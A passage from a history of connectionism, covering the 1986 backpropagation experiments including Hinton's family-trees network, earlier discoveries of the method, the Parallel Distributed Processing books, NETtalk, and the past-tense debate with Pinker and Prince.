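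| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | 0.027 × 1 = 0.027 | 1.027 |
| First input to B | 0 | −0.070 × 1 = −0.070 | −0.070 |
| Second input to A or B | any value | 0, because the input is 0 | unchanged |
| A to output | 1 | 0.139 × 0.731 = 0.102 | 1.102 |
| B to output | −2 | 0.139 × 0.5 = 0.070 | −1.930 |

With the new weights, the output rises from 0.433 to 0.470 and E falls from 0.161 to 0.140. Training repeats this many times for every example.

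If A and B had started with identical weights, they would have received identical error signals and stayed identical, so together they could have done no more than one unit. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this by starting with small random weights. They also used momentum, which adds part of the previous weight change, usually nine tenths, to the next one. This speeds up learning where the error landscape forms a long ravine with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Without momentum, the steps have to be tiny to keep the weights from bouncing between the sides.

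### The small experiments of 1986

In a network with hidden units, the error can have several low points. The weights can settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Many researchers expected this to ruin the method. The mathematics does not rule out such minima, so Rumelhart and colleagues tested the method on a series of small problems, several of them from Minsky and Papert's book.

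| Task | Hidden units | Presentations of each pattern | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 1 | 558 | 2 in hundreds of runs, both with a different layout |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 2,825 | None reported |
| Symmetry of six inputs | 2 | 1,425 | None reported |
| Passing four patterns through a single unit | 5 | 5,226 | None reported |
| Adding two 2-digit binary numbers | 3 | 3,020 | About half of runs with only 2 hidden units |
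| Telling T from C | A grid sharing one set of weights | 5,000 to 10,000 | None reported |

In the run with one hidden unit, the network's solution to the exclusive-or problem differed from the textbook one. The hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, and then turned off the output unit. The two failures occurred in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. Both ended in the same local minimum, where the network produced the correct output for two of the four patterns and 0.5 for the others. Further training made the weights larger but did not change the outputs. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that networks with more hidden units learned faster. The average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

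In the parity task, the network had to determine whether an odd or even number of inputs was on. The trained network's four hidden units acted as a counter, and the number of hidden units that came on depended only on how many inputs were on. Their weights to the output unit alternated between positive and negative, which turned the count into odd or even.

The symmetry result surprised Rumelhart and colleagues the most. The network had to decide whether a row of six inputs reads the same from both ends. Two hidden units are enough however long the row is, a simpler solution than any they had thought of. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) printed the weights of one such network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a four-page article in *Nature*. One hidden unit has weights of about 14.2, −3.6 and 7.2 from the left half of the row, and the same numbers mirrored with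 opposite signs from the right half. A symmetrical row therefore gives a total of zero. Since the sizes are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, each of the eight possible left halves gives a different sum, and only its mirror image can cancel it. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row turns on one of the two units, which switches off the output.

Rumelhart and colleagues also tested backpropagation on the encoder problem from the Boltzmann machine experiments, in which eight patterns have to pass through three hidden units. The network learned a different code for each pattern. The codes often used only on and off values, but in the published run, four of the eight included a unit at 0.5, a value that a Boltzmann unit cannot take at any one moment. In a more extreme version, four patterns had to pass through one hidden unit, which learned to represent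 them with outputs of about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

Binary addition was the only task the networks often failed to learn. With two hidden units, each has to compute one of the carries, and the unit for the higher digit needs the other unit's result. If the wrong unit began computing the lower digit's carry early in training, the network could not recover, and it got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it gave 4. Adding one hidden unit solved the problem every time. In the *Nature* article, Rumelhart and colleagues explained that extra connections add dimensions to the landscape, which provide ways round the barriers. They had found poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

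Sejnowski suggested the task of telling a T from a C, whatever its position or orientation, because he thought it would be hard for such networks. Each hidden unit received input from only a three-by-three patch of the image, and all of them had to use the same weights, so anything the network learned in one place applied everywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar arrangement in Japan, and it later became standard in image recognition. In one of several solutions the network found, the hidden units stayed on unless part of a letter fell within their patch. A T switched off 21 of them and a C only 20, because a T is less compact.

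The method also works for recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. Rumelhart and colleagues treated each moment as a separate layer, with the same weights between every pair of successive layers, and passed the errors backward through these layers. One network received two letters and had to produce four digits, two for each letter. For example, A followed by B gave 1, 2, 2, 3. After 260 sweeps through 20 of the 25 possible sequences, it completed four of the other five correctly, and all five when they repeated the training starting from different random weights.

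In most of these experiments, the network was trained on every possible pattern, so a perfect score did not show that it could handle new ones. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that on small problems the network sometimes found solutions that did not generalise. They nevertheless concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert, whose pessimism about learning in multilayer machines they called "misplaced". Minsky and Papert had wondered whether somebody would find a powerful convergence theorem for such machines. Rumelhart and colleagues had no such theorem, only evidence that backpropagation usually worked on problems with a handful of units.

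### Family trees

Hinton's experiment tested whether a network could generalise and learn its own distributed representations. He reported it at the 1986 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, and the *Nature* article also included it.

Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each, so each English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, link the people. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and aunt, and had to output everyone who fit, in this case Margaret and Jennifer.

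The input layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and 12 relationships. This local representation does not encode that Colin is more like Charlotte than like Roberto. The 24 person units feed a group of only six units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six, so the network must turn each person and each relationship into a pattern of activity across six units. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, where person and relationship interact. The central layer feeds another six units, which activate the 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

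Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible questions, in 1,500 sweeps through the set. After each update he shrank every weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay. A weight that does little to reduce the error shrinks toward zero, so the remaining weights are easier to interpret. Without weight decay, 573 sweeps were enough to reach negligible error.

He then looked at what made each of the six person units active.

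- Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian people.
- Unit 2 represented a person's generation, with an intermediate output for the middle one.
- Unit 6 represented the branch of the family.

The input did not specify nationality, generation or branch of the family, but the network learned to represent these features because they help to predict the answers. For example, an aunt belongs to the generation above, so the aunt of someone in the youngest generation must be in the middle one. Hinton called such steps micro-inferences. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same pattern, and what the network learned about one family also applied to the other.

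Hinton was surprised at first that no unit represented a person's sex. This was because the relationship determines the sex of the answer, whatever the sex of the first person. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six relationship units represented only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse" would have forced the network to represent the sex of the first person.

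The experiment joined two theories of meaning that had seemed to compete. Many psychologists thought of a concept as a set of features, while many AI researchers thought of it in terms of its relations to other concepts. Hinton's network learned features from relations alone and used them to infer further relations.

The evidence that the network could answer new questions is thin, because Hinton held back only four. He trained the network twice from different random weights. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. The *Nature* article mentions only the perfect result. Seven right out of eight is still far better than guessing among 24 people, and a method that relied on directly associating the first person with the answer would have done badly, since those pairs had never occurred in training. But the right answers stood out less clearly than in training, and the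 network always showed a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the other family.

Hinton later told Mitchell that there were 112 examples, 104 for training and 8 for testing. The 1986 papers give 104 examples, 100 for training and 4 for testing, and they are the better evidence. Both totals can be found in the family trees, which may explain the confusion. There are 112 combinations of person, relationship and answer. But the four youngest people each have two uncles and two aunts, so eight of the 112 are second answers to a question already counted, which leaves 104 questions.

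A recent rerun by cybertronai, a group that publishes its code online, suggests that the network's success on new questions depends heavily on the details of the setup. The group's network learned all the training facts in only six of ten runs, and on average got 1.9 of four held-out facts right. The rerun used no weight decay and chose the held-out facts at random, so it is not an exact repetition. The group considers its result a match for the original, but it credits Hinton with two correct answers out of four, which is not what he reported. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later presented a method that generalised better on family relationships than any published before it.

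Hinton also acknowledged that there was no general theory of how a set of examples should be extended to new cases, so he could only show that the network's guesses agreed with what people consider sensible.

### Hinton's return from the Boltzmann machine

Hinton had not expected any of this from backpropagation. He told Mitchell that he had thought it "a silly idea" and the Boltzmann machine much better. When he withdrew as an editor of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, he saw no point in putting his name on a book mainly about backpropagation. He now calls that a mistake. He and Sejnowski saw advantages in the Boltzmann machine as a theory of the brain, and it could also learn from data alone, whereas backpropagation needs somebody to supply the correct outputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concede in the *Nature* article that backpropagation is not a plausible model of how brains learn.

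Hinton dates his change of mind to 1984, but there is little record of how it happened. In the interview with Mitchell, he starts to explain what he figured out that year, then moves on to his move to Carnegie Mellon. The most likely reason is in the family-trees paper, where he says that he had tried several learning procedures to make networks find sensible distributed representations, and that backpropagation was the most successful so far. It was also much faster, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass for each example.

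The dates conflict as well. The Golden Goose Award profile says that Hinton gave up the editorship in 1985, a year after he was supposedly won back. He was certainly working on backpropagation by September 1985, since he co-wrote the technical report version of the chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985). Perhaps he returned to the method in 1984 as a practical tool while still expecting more from the Boltzmann machine as a theory, but no document from the time settles the question.

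Hinton told Mitchell that one of the *Nature* referees later told him the family-tree example had got the article accepted, because it showed that the network could learn meaningful representations. Hinton has also said that he guessed Stuart Sutherland, a well-known British psychologist, would be a referee and went to see him beforehand to explain the work at length. If both memories are right, a psychologist's interest in how concepts are represented helped the method reach a wide scientific audience. The example was also a tiny forerunner of today's language models, which predict the next word of a text.

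### Who had the method first

Several people had already worked out backpropagation or something close to it. The method uses the chain rule of calculus, which gives the effect of one quantity on another through a series of steps. The chain rule was much older than the 1980s, but backpropagation added an efficient way to apply it backward through a long computation.

In 1967 the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed training pattern classifiers by small steps of gradient descent, including some classifiers more complex than a perceptron. This is close to what Rumelhart did later, but Amari's work lacked a general procedure for passing errors back from layer to layer. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described such a procedure in his master's thesis in 1970 and published it in English in 1976. He wanted to find how the rounding errors at each step of a long calculation affect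 the final result. The procedure is the same as the backward pass, but he did not apply it to neural networks.

Paul Werbos included backpropagation in a proposal to Harvard in 1972, met resistance from his doctoral committee, and described the method in his 1974 dissertation, where he used it mainly for statistical forecasting. He published an application to neural networks in 1982. In Mind Matters' *How Marvin Minsky Inspired Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Werbos sums up Minsky's attitude to multilayer networks as "If I can't do it, it must be impossible."

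David Parker and Yann LeCun developed versions of backpropagation at about the same time as the San Diego group. Parker called his "learning-logic" and described it in a 1985 report, stressing that it lets a parallel computer program itself. LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris, published a related scheme in French in 1985 that passes back desired states for the hidden units instead of slopes. Rumelhart and colleagues credited both men in 1986 and described Parker's derivation as independent. But neither the *Nature* article, which has only four references, nor the chapter mentions Linnainmaa or Werbos.

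In *Backstory of backpropagation*, Liu reports that Rumelhart freely admitted leaving out earlier work because it was so obscure, and concludes that Rumelhart has "no priority, but paternity". Liu suggests that bad luck may best explain why nobody found the method during the first wave of neural network research around 1960. Liu also suggests that researchers believed real neurons were strictly on or off, thought of learning as a search for logical functions, and distrusted gradient descent because of local minima. The first two reasons would have led them to the threshold unit, whose output has no useful slope.

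Hinton does not claim that the group invented backpropagation. "We didn't invent it," he told Mitchell, adding that they had shown it worked for learning representations. He gives Rumelhart most of the credit within the group, as does the Golden Goose Award profile, which describes Rumelhart as developing the method systematically with Hinton and Williams. Rumelhart's sons recall that he seldom chose to put his name first on a publication, but he is the first author of both backpropagation papers. Hinton contributed the idea of starting from an objective function, some of the experiments and, most importantly, the family trees example.

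McClelland, who was not a co-author, thinks that these demonstrations made the difference. Others had the algorithm, but Rumelhart and Hinton showed what it could do on problems that psychologists and AI researchers already cared about. By mid-1987, according to an *Introduction* to a reprint of the two papers, backpropagation was the most popular way to train multilayer networks and considerably faster than the Boltzmann machine. In the Golden Goose Award profile, Hinton recalls, "We thought it would solve everything." It did not come close to doing so until 25 years later, with much faster computers.

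## The Parallel Distributed Processing books, 1982–1990

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) includes the long account of backpropagation as one of its 26 chapters. The other chapters in the two volumes cover the mathematics of networks or their application to perception, memory, language and the brain.

Hinton returned to Britain in 1980 for a post at the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, where, as he told Mitchell, he designed a computer display meant to replace a wall-sized board showing the state of the telephone network. In December 1981 Hinton, Rumelhart and McClelland agreed to explore what network models implied and to write up their conclusions in a short book. They expected this to take about six months, but it took four years.

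### The research group

Hinton returned to San Diego in January 1982, and the three men gathered colleagues into a discussion group that met twice a week. They first needed a name for their models. "Associative memory", the term in Hinton and Anderson's book, implied that the networks only remembered things, but the group thought of them as general processing systems. They chose "parallel distributed processing" because many units work at once and both the representations and the control of the process are spread over the units.

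Besides the three founders, the 16 people listed on the title page include the psychologist Donald Norman, the linguist Jeffrey Elman, the mathematician Ronald Williams, and Paul Smolensky and Terrence Sejnowski, who had both trained in physics. Francis Crick and David Zipser had come from molecular biology. Michael Jordan, then a doctoral student, wrote the chapter on linear algebra and later became a leading figure in machine learning.

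McClelland recalls in *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)* that he, Rumelhart, Hinton and Smolensky laid out the overall framework in those six months. The three founders planned the first three chapters together. McClelland's introduced the approach, Rumelhart's set out the general framework, and Hinton's explained distributed representations.

Hinton then left for Carnegie Mellon. He warned the head of computer science there that he didn't know any computer science, and the head replied that the department had people who did. McClelland left for a sabbatical in Boston and later joined Hinton in Pittsburgh. The San Diego group kept meeting, with five to more than 15 people, and a second group of about 15 formed at Carnegie Mellon.

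Rumelhart seemed to be producing little during this time. When McClelland asked what he was doing, he would answer "oh nothing" or say he was working on a graphics program. He was developing backpropagation. The graphics program drew Hopfield's energy landscape upside down, so that the network climbed towards the best interpretation, and Rumelhart used it to explain how people draw on general knowledge of familiar situations. In McClelland's account, the work on backpropagation came after the middle of 1982, while Hinton dates it to the first half of that year. Rumelhart may have had the idea while Hinton was there and spent the following years making it work.

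The Golden Goose Award profile dates Hinton's withdrawal as an editor to 1985, and Hinton remembers it as a last-minute decision, but McClelland and Rumelhart's preface, written in December 1985, suggests that he withdrew earlier. They wrote that Hinton began working with Sejnowski shortly after leaving San Diego in 1982 and decided to become a contributor instead of an editor so that he could spend more time on the Boltzmann machine. The book had barely been started in 1982, so a low opinion of backpropagation is unlikely to have been his main reason for withdrawing. Even in the finished work, only one chapter is about backpropagation, and Hinton co-wrote six chapters.

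### Who paid

The main support came from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private California foundation that grew out of a military software company. The foundation gave Norman and Rumelhart a grant for the group and separately supported Crick, Hinton, Sejnowski and Zipser. Rumelhart and McClelland particularly thanked Charlie Smith, who had worked at the foundation, for seeing the appeal of the approach very early and understanding that the group needed computers.

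The National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the letter model, supported some of McClelland's work. The National Institute of Mental Health paid part of McClelland's salary and funded fellowships for Smolensky and Paul Munro.

### Why the group wanted parallel models

McClelland opened the first chapter with ordinary actions that must satisfy many conditions at once. He described reaching for a small knob on his desk, to the left of a coffee cup and next to his computer terminal. His arm turned as it dropped, and he found himself holding the knob with his hand upside down. The position looked awkward, but it avoided both the cup and the terminal.

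Language works in a similar way. In an experiment by Isenberg and colleagues, people heard a sound halfway between "to" and "the", followed by a word. They heard the sound as "the" before "joke", which people tend to think of as a noun, and as "to" before "drive", which they tend to think of as a verb, so the later word helped to determine the earlier one. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give a similar example from grammar. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", the binoculars are the means of seeing, but in "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", they belong to the birdwatcher. Both sentences have the same order of word types, so a program that settles the grammar before considering the meaning cannot tell them apart.

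The group also concluded from the speed of human perception that the brain must weigh clues simultaneously. Neurons are slow and noisy compared with electronic parts, yet people recognise a word in a fraction of a second. A program that checks conditions one at a time slows down with each condition added, but people usually get faster when they have more clues. The group accepted that people think one thought after another over seconds and minutes, and its models described what happens within each of those steps.

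### The eight components

Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland wanted a description general enough to cover every model in the book and many outside it. They listed eight things a modeller has to specify, which the letter model of 1981 illustrates.

| Component | What it specifies | In the letter model |
|---|---|---|
| Processing units | What each unit stands for | Line segments, letters or words |
| State of activation | The values a unit can take | Numbers between −0.2 and 1 |
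| Output function | What a unit sends to others | Its activation if above zero, otherwise nothing |
| Pattern of connectivity | The weights between units | Excitation between a word and its letters, inhibition between rival words |
| Propagation rule | How incoming signals combine | Total excitation minus total inhibition |
| Activation rule | How a unit's activation changes | The input moves it up or down, and it drifts back to a resting level |
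| Learning rule | How experience changes the weights | None |
| Environment | Which inputs occur, and how often | Brief displays of letters |

The gap in the seventh row is what the group spent most of the following years trying to fill. They wrote nearly all the learning rules then in use in one form:

change in weight = g(receiver's activation, teaching input) × h(sender's output, weight).

Here g and h stand for whatever functions the modeller chooses, and the teaching input is the value that the receiving unit should have had. With η as the size of the step, three familiar choices are

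- Hebb's rule: η × receiver's activation × sender's output
- the delta rule: η × (teaching input − receiver's activation) × sender's output
- Grossberg's rule: η × receiver's activation × (sender's output − weight).

The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active. In its simple form, his rule lets a weight grow without limit. In Grossberg's version, the weight stops growing when it equals the sender's output. If the weight starts at 0.2, both units have an output of 1 and the learning rate η is 0.5, the weight rises to 0.6, then to 0.8, and continues towards 1. If the receiver is active while the sender is silent, the weight falls. A unit's weights therefore come to resemble the patterns that activate it, without a teacher. Rumelhart and Zipser used a variant in their chapter on competitive learning, where units compete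 to respond to each input and only the winner learns.

The common notation also simplified an old dispute in psychology over whether perception works only from the bottom up, from the senses to meaning, or also from the top down. The weights of a network with 12 units in three levels of four can be written in a grid, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. The weights for downward connections are all zero in a purely bottom-up system, as are those for upward connections in a purely top-down one. The letter model has nonzero weights in both directions. The dispute becomes a question of which weights are zero, and a network with levels is a restricted case of one in which any unit can affect any other.

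The grid also gives a short proof that hidden units are useless in a network whose units merely put out their weighted sums. One step multiplies the activity by the grid W, so after t steps

activity = Wᵗ × starting activity.

But Wᵗ is just another grid of weights, so a different network could produce the same result in a single step.

The timing of the updates also matters. Suppose two units are both off, and each switches on when the other is off and switches off when the other is on. If they update together, they both switch on, then both switch off, and so on forever. If they update one at a time, the first switches on, the second stays off, and the network is stable. Hopfield had updated his units at random moments, and the Boltzmann machine does the same.

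The framework covers so many models that it rules out very little. It allows a word to be represented by one unit or by a pattern over thousands of units, and it allows learning with or without a teacher. An experiment can show that a particular model is wrong, as Massaro's did with the speech model, but no single experiment could refute the framework. Its usefulness depended on whether its models explained things that symbolic models did not.

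### What the two volumes contain

The first volume is mostly theory and the second mostly applications.

| Part | Chapters | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–4 | Overview: the case for the approach, the framework, distributed representations |
| II | 5–8 | Learning: competitive learning, harmony theory, the Boltzmann machine, backpropagation |
| III | 9–13 | Mathematics and tools, including a program for simulating networks |
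| IV | 14–19 | Psychology: general knowledge, speech, reading, memory, past tenses, sentences |
| V | 20–25 | The brain: cortex, how animals recognise places, early development, amnesia |
| VI | 26 | Reflections by Norman |

McClelland wrote or co-wrote 12 chapters and Rumelhart ten. They said they hoped mainly to offer cognitive psychologists an alternative to the models of the previous decade, but they also had computer scientists and neuroscientists in mind as readers. They liked that parallel distributed processing models resembled the brain, but wrote that their main reasons for using them were psychological and computational.

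### Crick and the real cortex

Crick, who worked at the Salk Institute near the university, had become interested in how the brain supports visual perception and came to the group's meetings. He and Chisato Asanuma, also at the Salk Institute, wrote the chapter on the anatomy and physiology of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Wellcome Collection's *1986... aspects of anatomy... physiology... cerebral cortex* lists three files of his drafts and working papers for the chapter, the earliest from 1972.

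Units in the models differ from cortical neurons in important ways. In the letter model, the unit for a final R excites "wear" and inhibits "work", but a cortical neuron generally either excites or inhibits all the neurons it contacts. Long connections between areas of the cortex come from excitatory neurons, and inhibition is mostly local. In many of the models a single strong connection can switch a unit on or off, but a cortical neuron normally needs many inputs at about the same time to fire.

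A modeller can work around the first difference by having the R neuron excite "wear" directly and also excite a nearby inhibitory neuron, which then inhibits "work". This has the same effect, with an extra cell and a slight delay, but it suggests that a unit is better understood as a summary of what several neurons do than as a model of a single neuron.

### How the approach spread

Other publications have cited the books more than 30,000 times, according to the Golden Goose Award profile. MIT Press had reached the twelfth printing of the first volume by 1999. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, quotes a 1987 *New York Times* reviewer who called connectionism a promising line of research that would be a major scientific achievement if future work succeeded. Plunkett (1988) published a 30-page introduction to the approach, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, in the Danish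 journal *Psyke & Logos*.

Readers could also try the models themselves, using software that came with a handbook McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1988. A psychologist with a personal computer could run backpropagation or the letter model, change the weights and watch the effect without writing the program. McClelland taught what he called "the PDP class" at Carnegie Mellon from about 1986 to 1995, and in the preface to a later edition of the handbook he credits the first students with inspiring it.

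Carnegie Mellon also ran summer schools on connectionist models in 1986 and 1988, and San Diego held one in 1990. LeCun, who had worked out his own version of backpropagation in Paris, attended the 1986 school. The researchers who had described themselves as isolated in 1979 had held workshops almost every year since. In November 1987 the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NIPS, met in Denver and brought them together with engineers and physicists. The conference is now one of the largest in machine learning.

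The change was most visible among cognitive scientists. In 1988 Smolensky wrote that recent meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to look like "connectionist pep rallies". Smolensky belonged to the group and was not neutral, but the society did choose McClelland as its president for 1991–92, according to *McClelland VITA* (2016). Mainstream AI was slower to change. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, the revival took place largely outside the elite AI community centred on MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, even though Hinton worked at Carnegie Mellon.

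### NETtalk

NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, was the demonstration that best conveyed the idea to outsiders. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described it in a 1986 Johns Hopkins technical report and in an article the next year. English spelling suited the demonstration because it mostly follows rules but has many exceptions. The letter C, for example, sounds different in "cat", "city" and "ocean".

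NETtalk takes seven letters at a time as input and has to produce the sound of the middle one, with the three letters on either side as context. The text then moves along by one letter. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and the gaps between words, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most of the output units stand for features of speech sounds, such as whether the lips close or the vocal cords vibrate, and the rest mark stress and syllable boundaries. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network's 18,629 weights and thresholds by backpropagation and sent its output to a commercial speech synthesiser so that people could listen to it.

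The network trained on a 1,024-word transcript of a child's informal speech. At first it babbled, because it had learned to tell vowels from consonants but gave nearly every vowel the same sound. It then began to mark the gaps between words, and after about ten passes through the text a listener could understand much of its speech. After 50 passes, its output was closest to the correct sound for 95% of the letters. On another 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, the figure was 78%.

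This is good generalisation, but not fluent reading. If the errors fell at random, a network that is right 78% of the time would pronounce only about 29% of five-letter words without a mistake. Part of the success came from the regularity of English rather than from the hidden units. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained networks on 1,000 common words from a dictionary, one without hidden units got 82% of the sounds right, and one with 120 hidden units got 98%. The designers also did some of the work in advance by choosing the features of speech and matching each letter in the training text to its sound.

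### The group disperses

By December 1985, a few months before the books appeared, only seven of the 16 members still had addresses in San Diego. Smolensky had moved to Colorado, Jordan to Massachusetts and Munro to Pittsburgh. Rumelhart left for Stanford in 1987 and led a research group there until a degenerative brain disease ended his work in the 1990s. McClelland stayed at Carnegie Mellon and continued to model memory, language and reading.

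Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he opposed the involvement of American computer scientists in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield.

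## Objections from linguists, philosophers and psychologists, from 1987

Crick soon objected that brains do not work like the models in the books. Linguists and philosophers argued that minds do not work like the models either, because people follow rules and combine symbols. Two long papers making this argument appeared in a special issue of the journal *Cognition* in 1988. One criticized a single network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained on English verbs.

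### A network that learned the past tense

Young children start with a few past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and get them right. Later they say "comed" or "camed". At this stage they can also form the past tense of verbs they have never heard, so a child who learns that "to rick" is an action will say "ricked". The correct irregular forms return over several years. Linguists took the errors as evidence that the child had discovered a rule.

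In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the 1986 books, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce this sequence in a system that contained no rule. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular pattern, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and none of the balls contains the rule.

The network received the sound of a verb and had to produce the sound of its past tense. Words vary in length but the network had a fixed number of units, so Rumelhart and McClelland described each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has the triples start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, far too many for the computers of the time, so they broke each sound into features, such as being a vowel or being made at the front of the mouth. Each unit then stood for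 a combination such as "a vowel between two interrupted consonants", which "came" shares with many other words.

The network had 460 such units for input and 460 for output, with every input unit connected to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 weights. It had no hidden units, so it did not need backpropagation. The output units fired probabilistically, like those of a Boltzmann machine, and the network learned by Rosenblatt's perceptron rule.

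A toy network in the same chapter shows why such a system might go through the children's stages. It has eight input and eight output units. In 17 of its 18 training patterns, the output copies the input except that unit 7 becomes unit 8 or the reverse, so 2, 4 and 7 gives 2, 4 and 8. The exception is 1, 4 and 7, which gives 1, 4 and 7. When the network trains on the exception and one regular pattern, it learns both equally well, getting each output unit right about 90% of the time. After ten rounds with all 18 patterns, it wrongly produces 1, 4 and 8 for the exception, because the regular patterns have strengthened the weight from input 7 to output 8. Once it makes hardly any mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections come from the exception. The weights from units 1 and 4 slowly adjust, and after 500 rounds the network almost always gets everything right.

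For the full simulation, Rumelhart and McClelland ranked 506 verbs by frequency. They trained the network for ten rounds on the ten most frequent, eight of which were irregular. Then they added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. Accuracy on the early irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 rounds, forms like "comed" and "camed" were together stronger than "came". The correct forms gradually recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. As in children, the "camed" type of error became more common relative to the "comed" type as learning went on.

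Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on the remaining 86 verbs, which were not in its training set. They counted any form whose strength exceeded 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a response. The network produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "weeped" and "clinged". Its results on the 72 regular verbs were mixed.

| Responses to an unseen regular verb | Number of verbs |
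|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| No form strong enough | 6 |

The network succeeded on 83% of the 72 verbs if one counts the 12 for which it produced the correct form alongside another, and on 67% if one does not. Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that it produced the correct form for 60 of the 66 verbs that drew any response. Their critics counted 24 failures out of 72.

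### Pinker and Prince's attack

The critics were Steven Pinker, a psychologist at MIT, and Alan Prince, a linguist at Brandeis University. In *On Language and Connectionism*, they called the model a "tour de force" and wished that other theories of language learning were as precise, but then criticized it in detail.

Pinker and Prince's most damaging point concerned the dip in the network's accuracy on irregular verbs, which began in exactly the round when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the jump by arguing that children learn the past tense only of verbs they already know well, and that their vocabulary suddenly expands at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against transcripts of children's speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began.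 Because the network's behaviour depended on the mix of verbs it was trained on, a different training schedule could have produced a different curve.

They also showed that the triples lose information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") contain exactly the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. Conversely, "slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds.

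The network also had no way to represent "any verb stem". A rule that adds "-ed" to a stem works whatever the stem sounds like, but the network had only learned responses to particular sounds. It gave no answer for "jump" or "pump" and produced "membled" for "mail", whereas people readily add "-ed" even to an invented verb as odd as "ploamph". The past tense of some real verbs depends on more than sound. In hockey, the past tense of "high-stick" is "high-sticked", not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from the noun "stick". The network received no information about where a verb came from.

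Pinker and Prince concluded that people memorise irregular forms and produce regular ones by rule. To show that overgeneralising does not require a network, they sketched a program that collects candidate rules from examples. It scores each rule by multiplying its strength, the number of verbs that have followed it, by how well it fits the current verb. Suppose the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a fit of 0.75 for "speak", so it scores 0.75, while the regular rule has a fit of only 0.2. After two regular verbs, the regular rule scores 0.4 and the program produces "spoke". After four, it scores 0.8 and the program produces "speaked".

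The sketch weakened the case for the network, since the children's errors were no longer evidence for it. But the sketch was not a working theory, and Pinker and Prince admitted that no rule-based account was as explicit as the model they were criticising. Several of their objections, including the one about *algal*, applied to the triples and not to neural networks in general.

### Later networks and language models

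Other researchers soon changed the parts of the model that Pinker and Prince had attacked. In 1991, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman used hidden units and backpropagation, and found that their network began to get individual verbs wrong and later got them right again, without any sudden change in the training mixture. They noted that children's errors also come and go verb by verb. But their network learned an artificial language in which every word had three syllables. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) lists 13 follow-ups published up to 2000, most of which could not handle words of varying length.

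Kirov and Cotterell then tried the kind of network that translation systems used at the time. It reads a word one sound at a time and writes the past tense the same way, so it needs no triples. They trained it on 80% of a collection of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and compared it with a program that learns explicit rules.

| Percentage correct | Rule-learning program | Network |
|---|---|---|
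| Regular verbs from training | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| New regular verbs | 100 | 98.9 |
| Irregular verbs from training | 0 | 97.6 |
| New irregular verbs | 0 | 28.6 |

A person would also be expected to score low in the last row, because people cannot know that an unfamiliar verb is irregular. The network's mistakes on irregular verbs all added the regular ending, as in "throwed". It never produced blends such as "ated", and it correctly produced "slung" by analogy with similar verbs such as "fling". During training its past tense of "cling" changed from "clinged" to "clung" to "cling", back to "clinged" and then to "clung" again. One network learned both regular and irregular verbs, which answers the charge that such a system cannot master the past tense.

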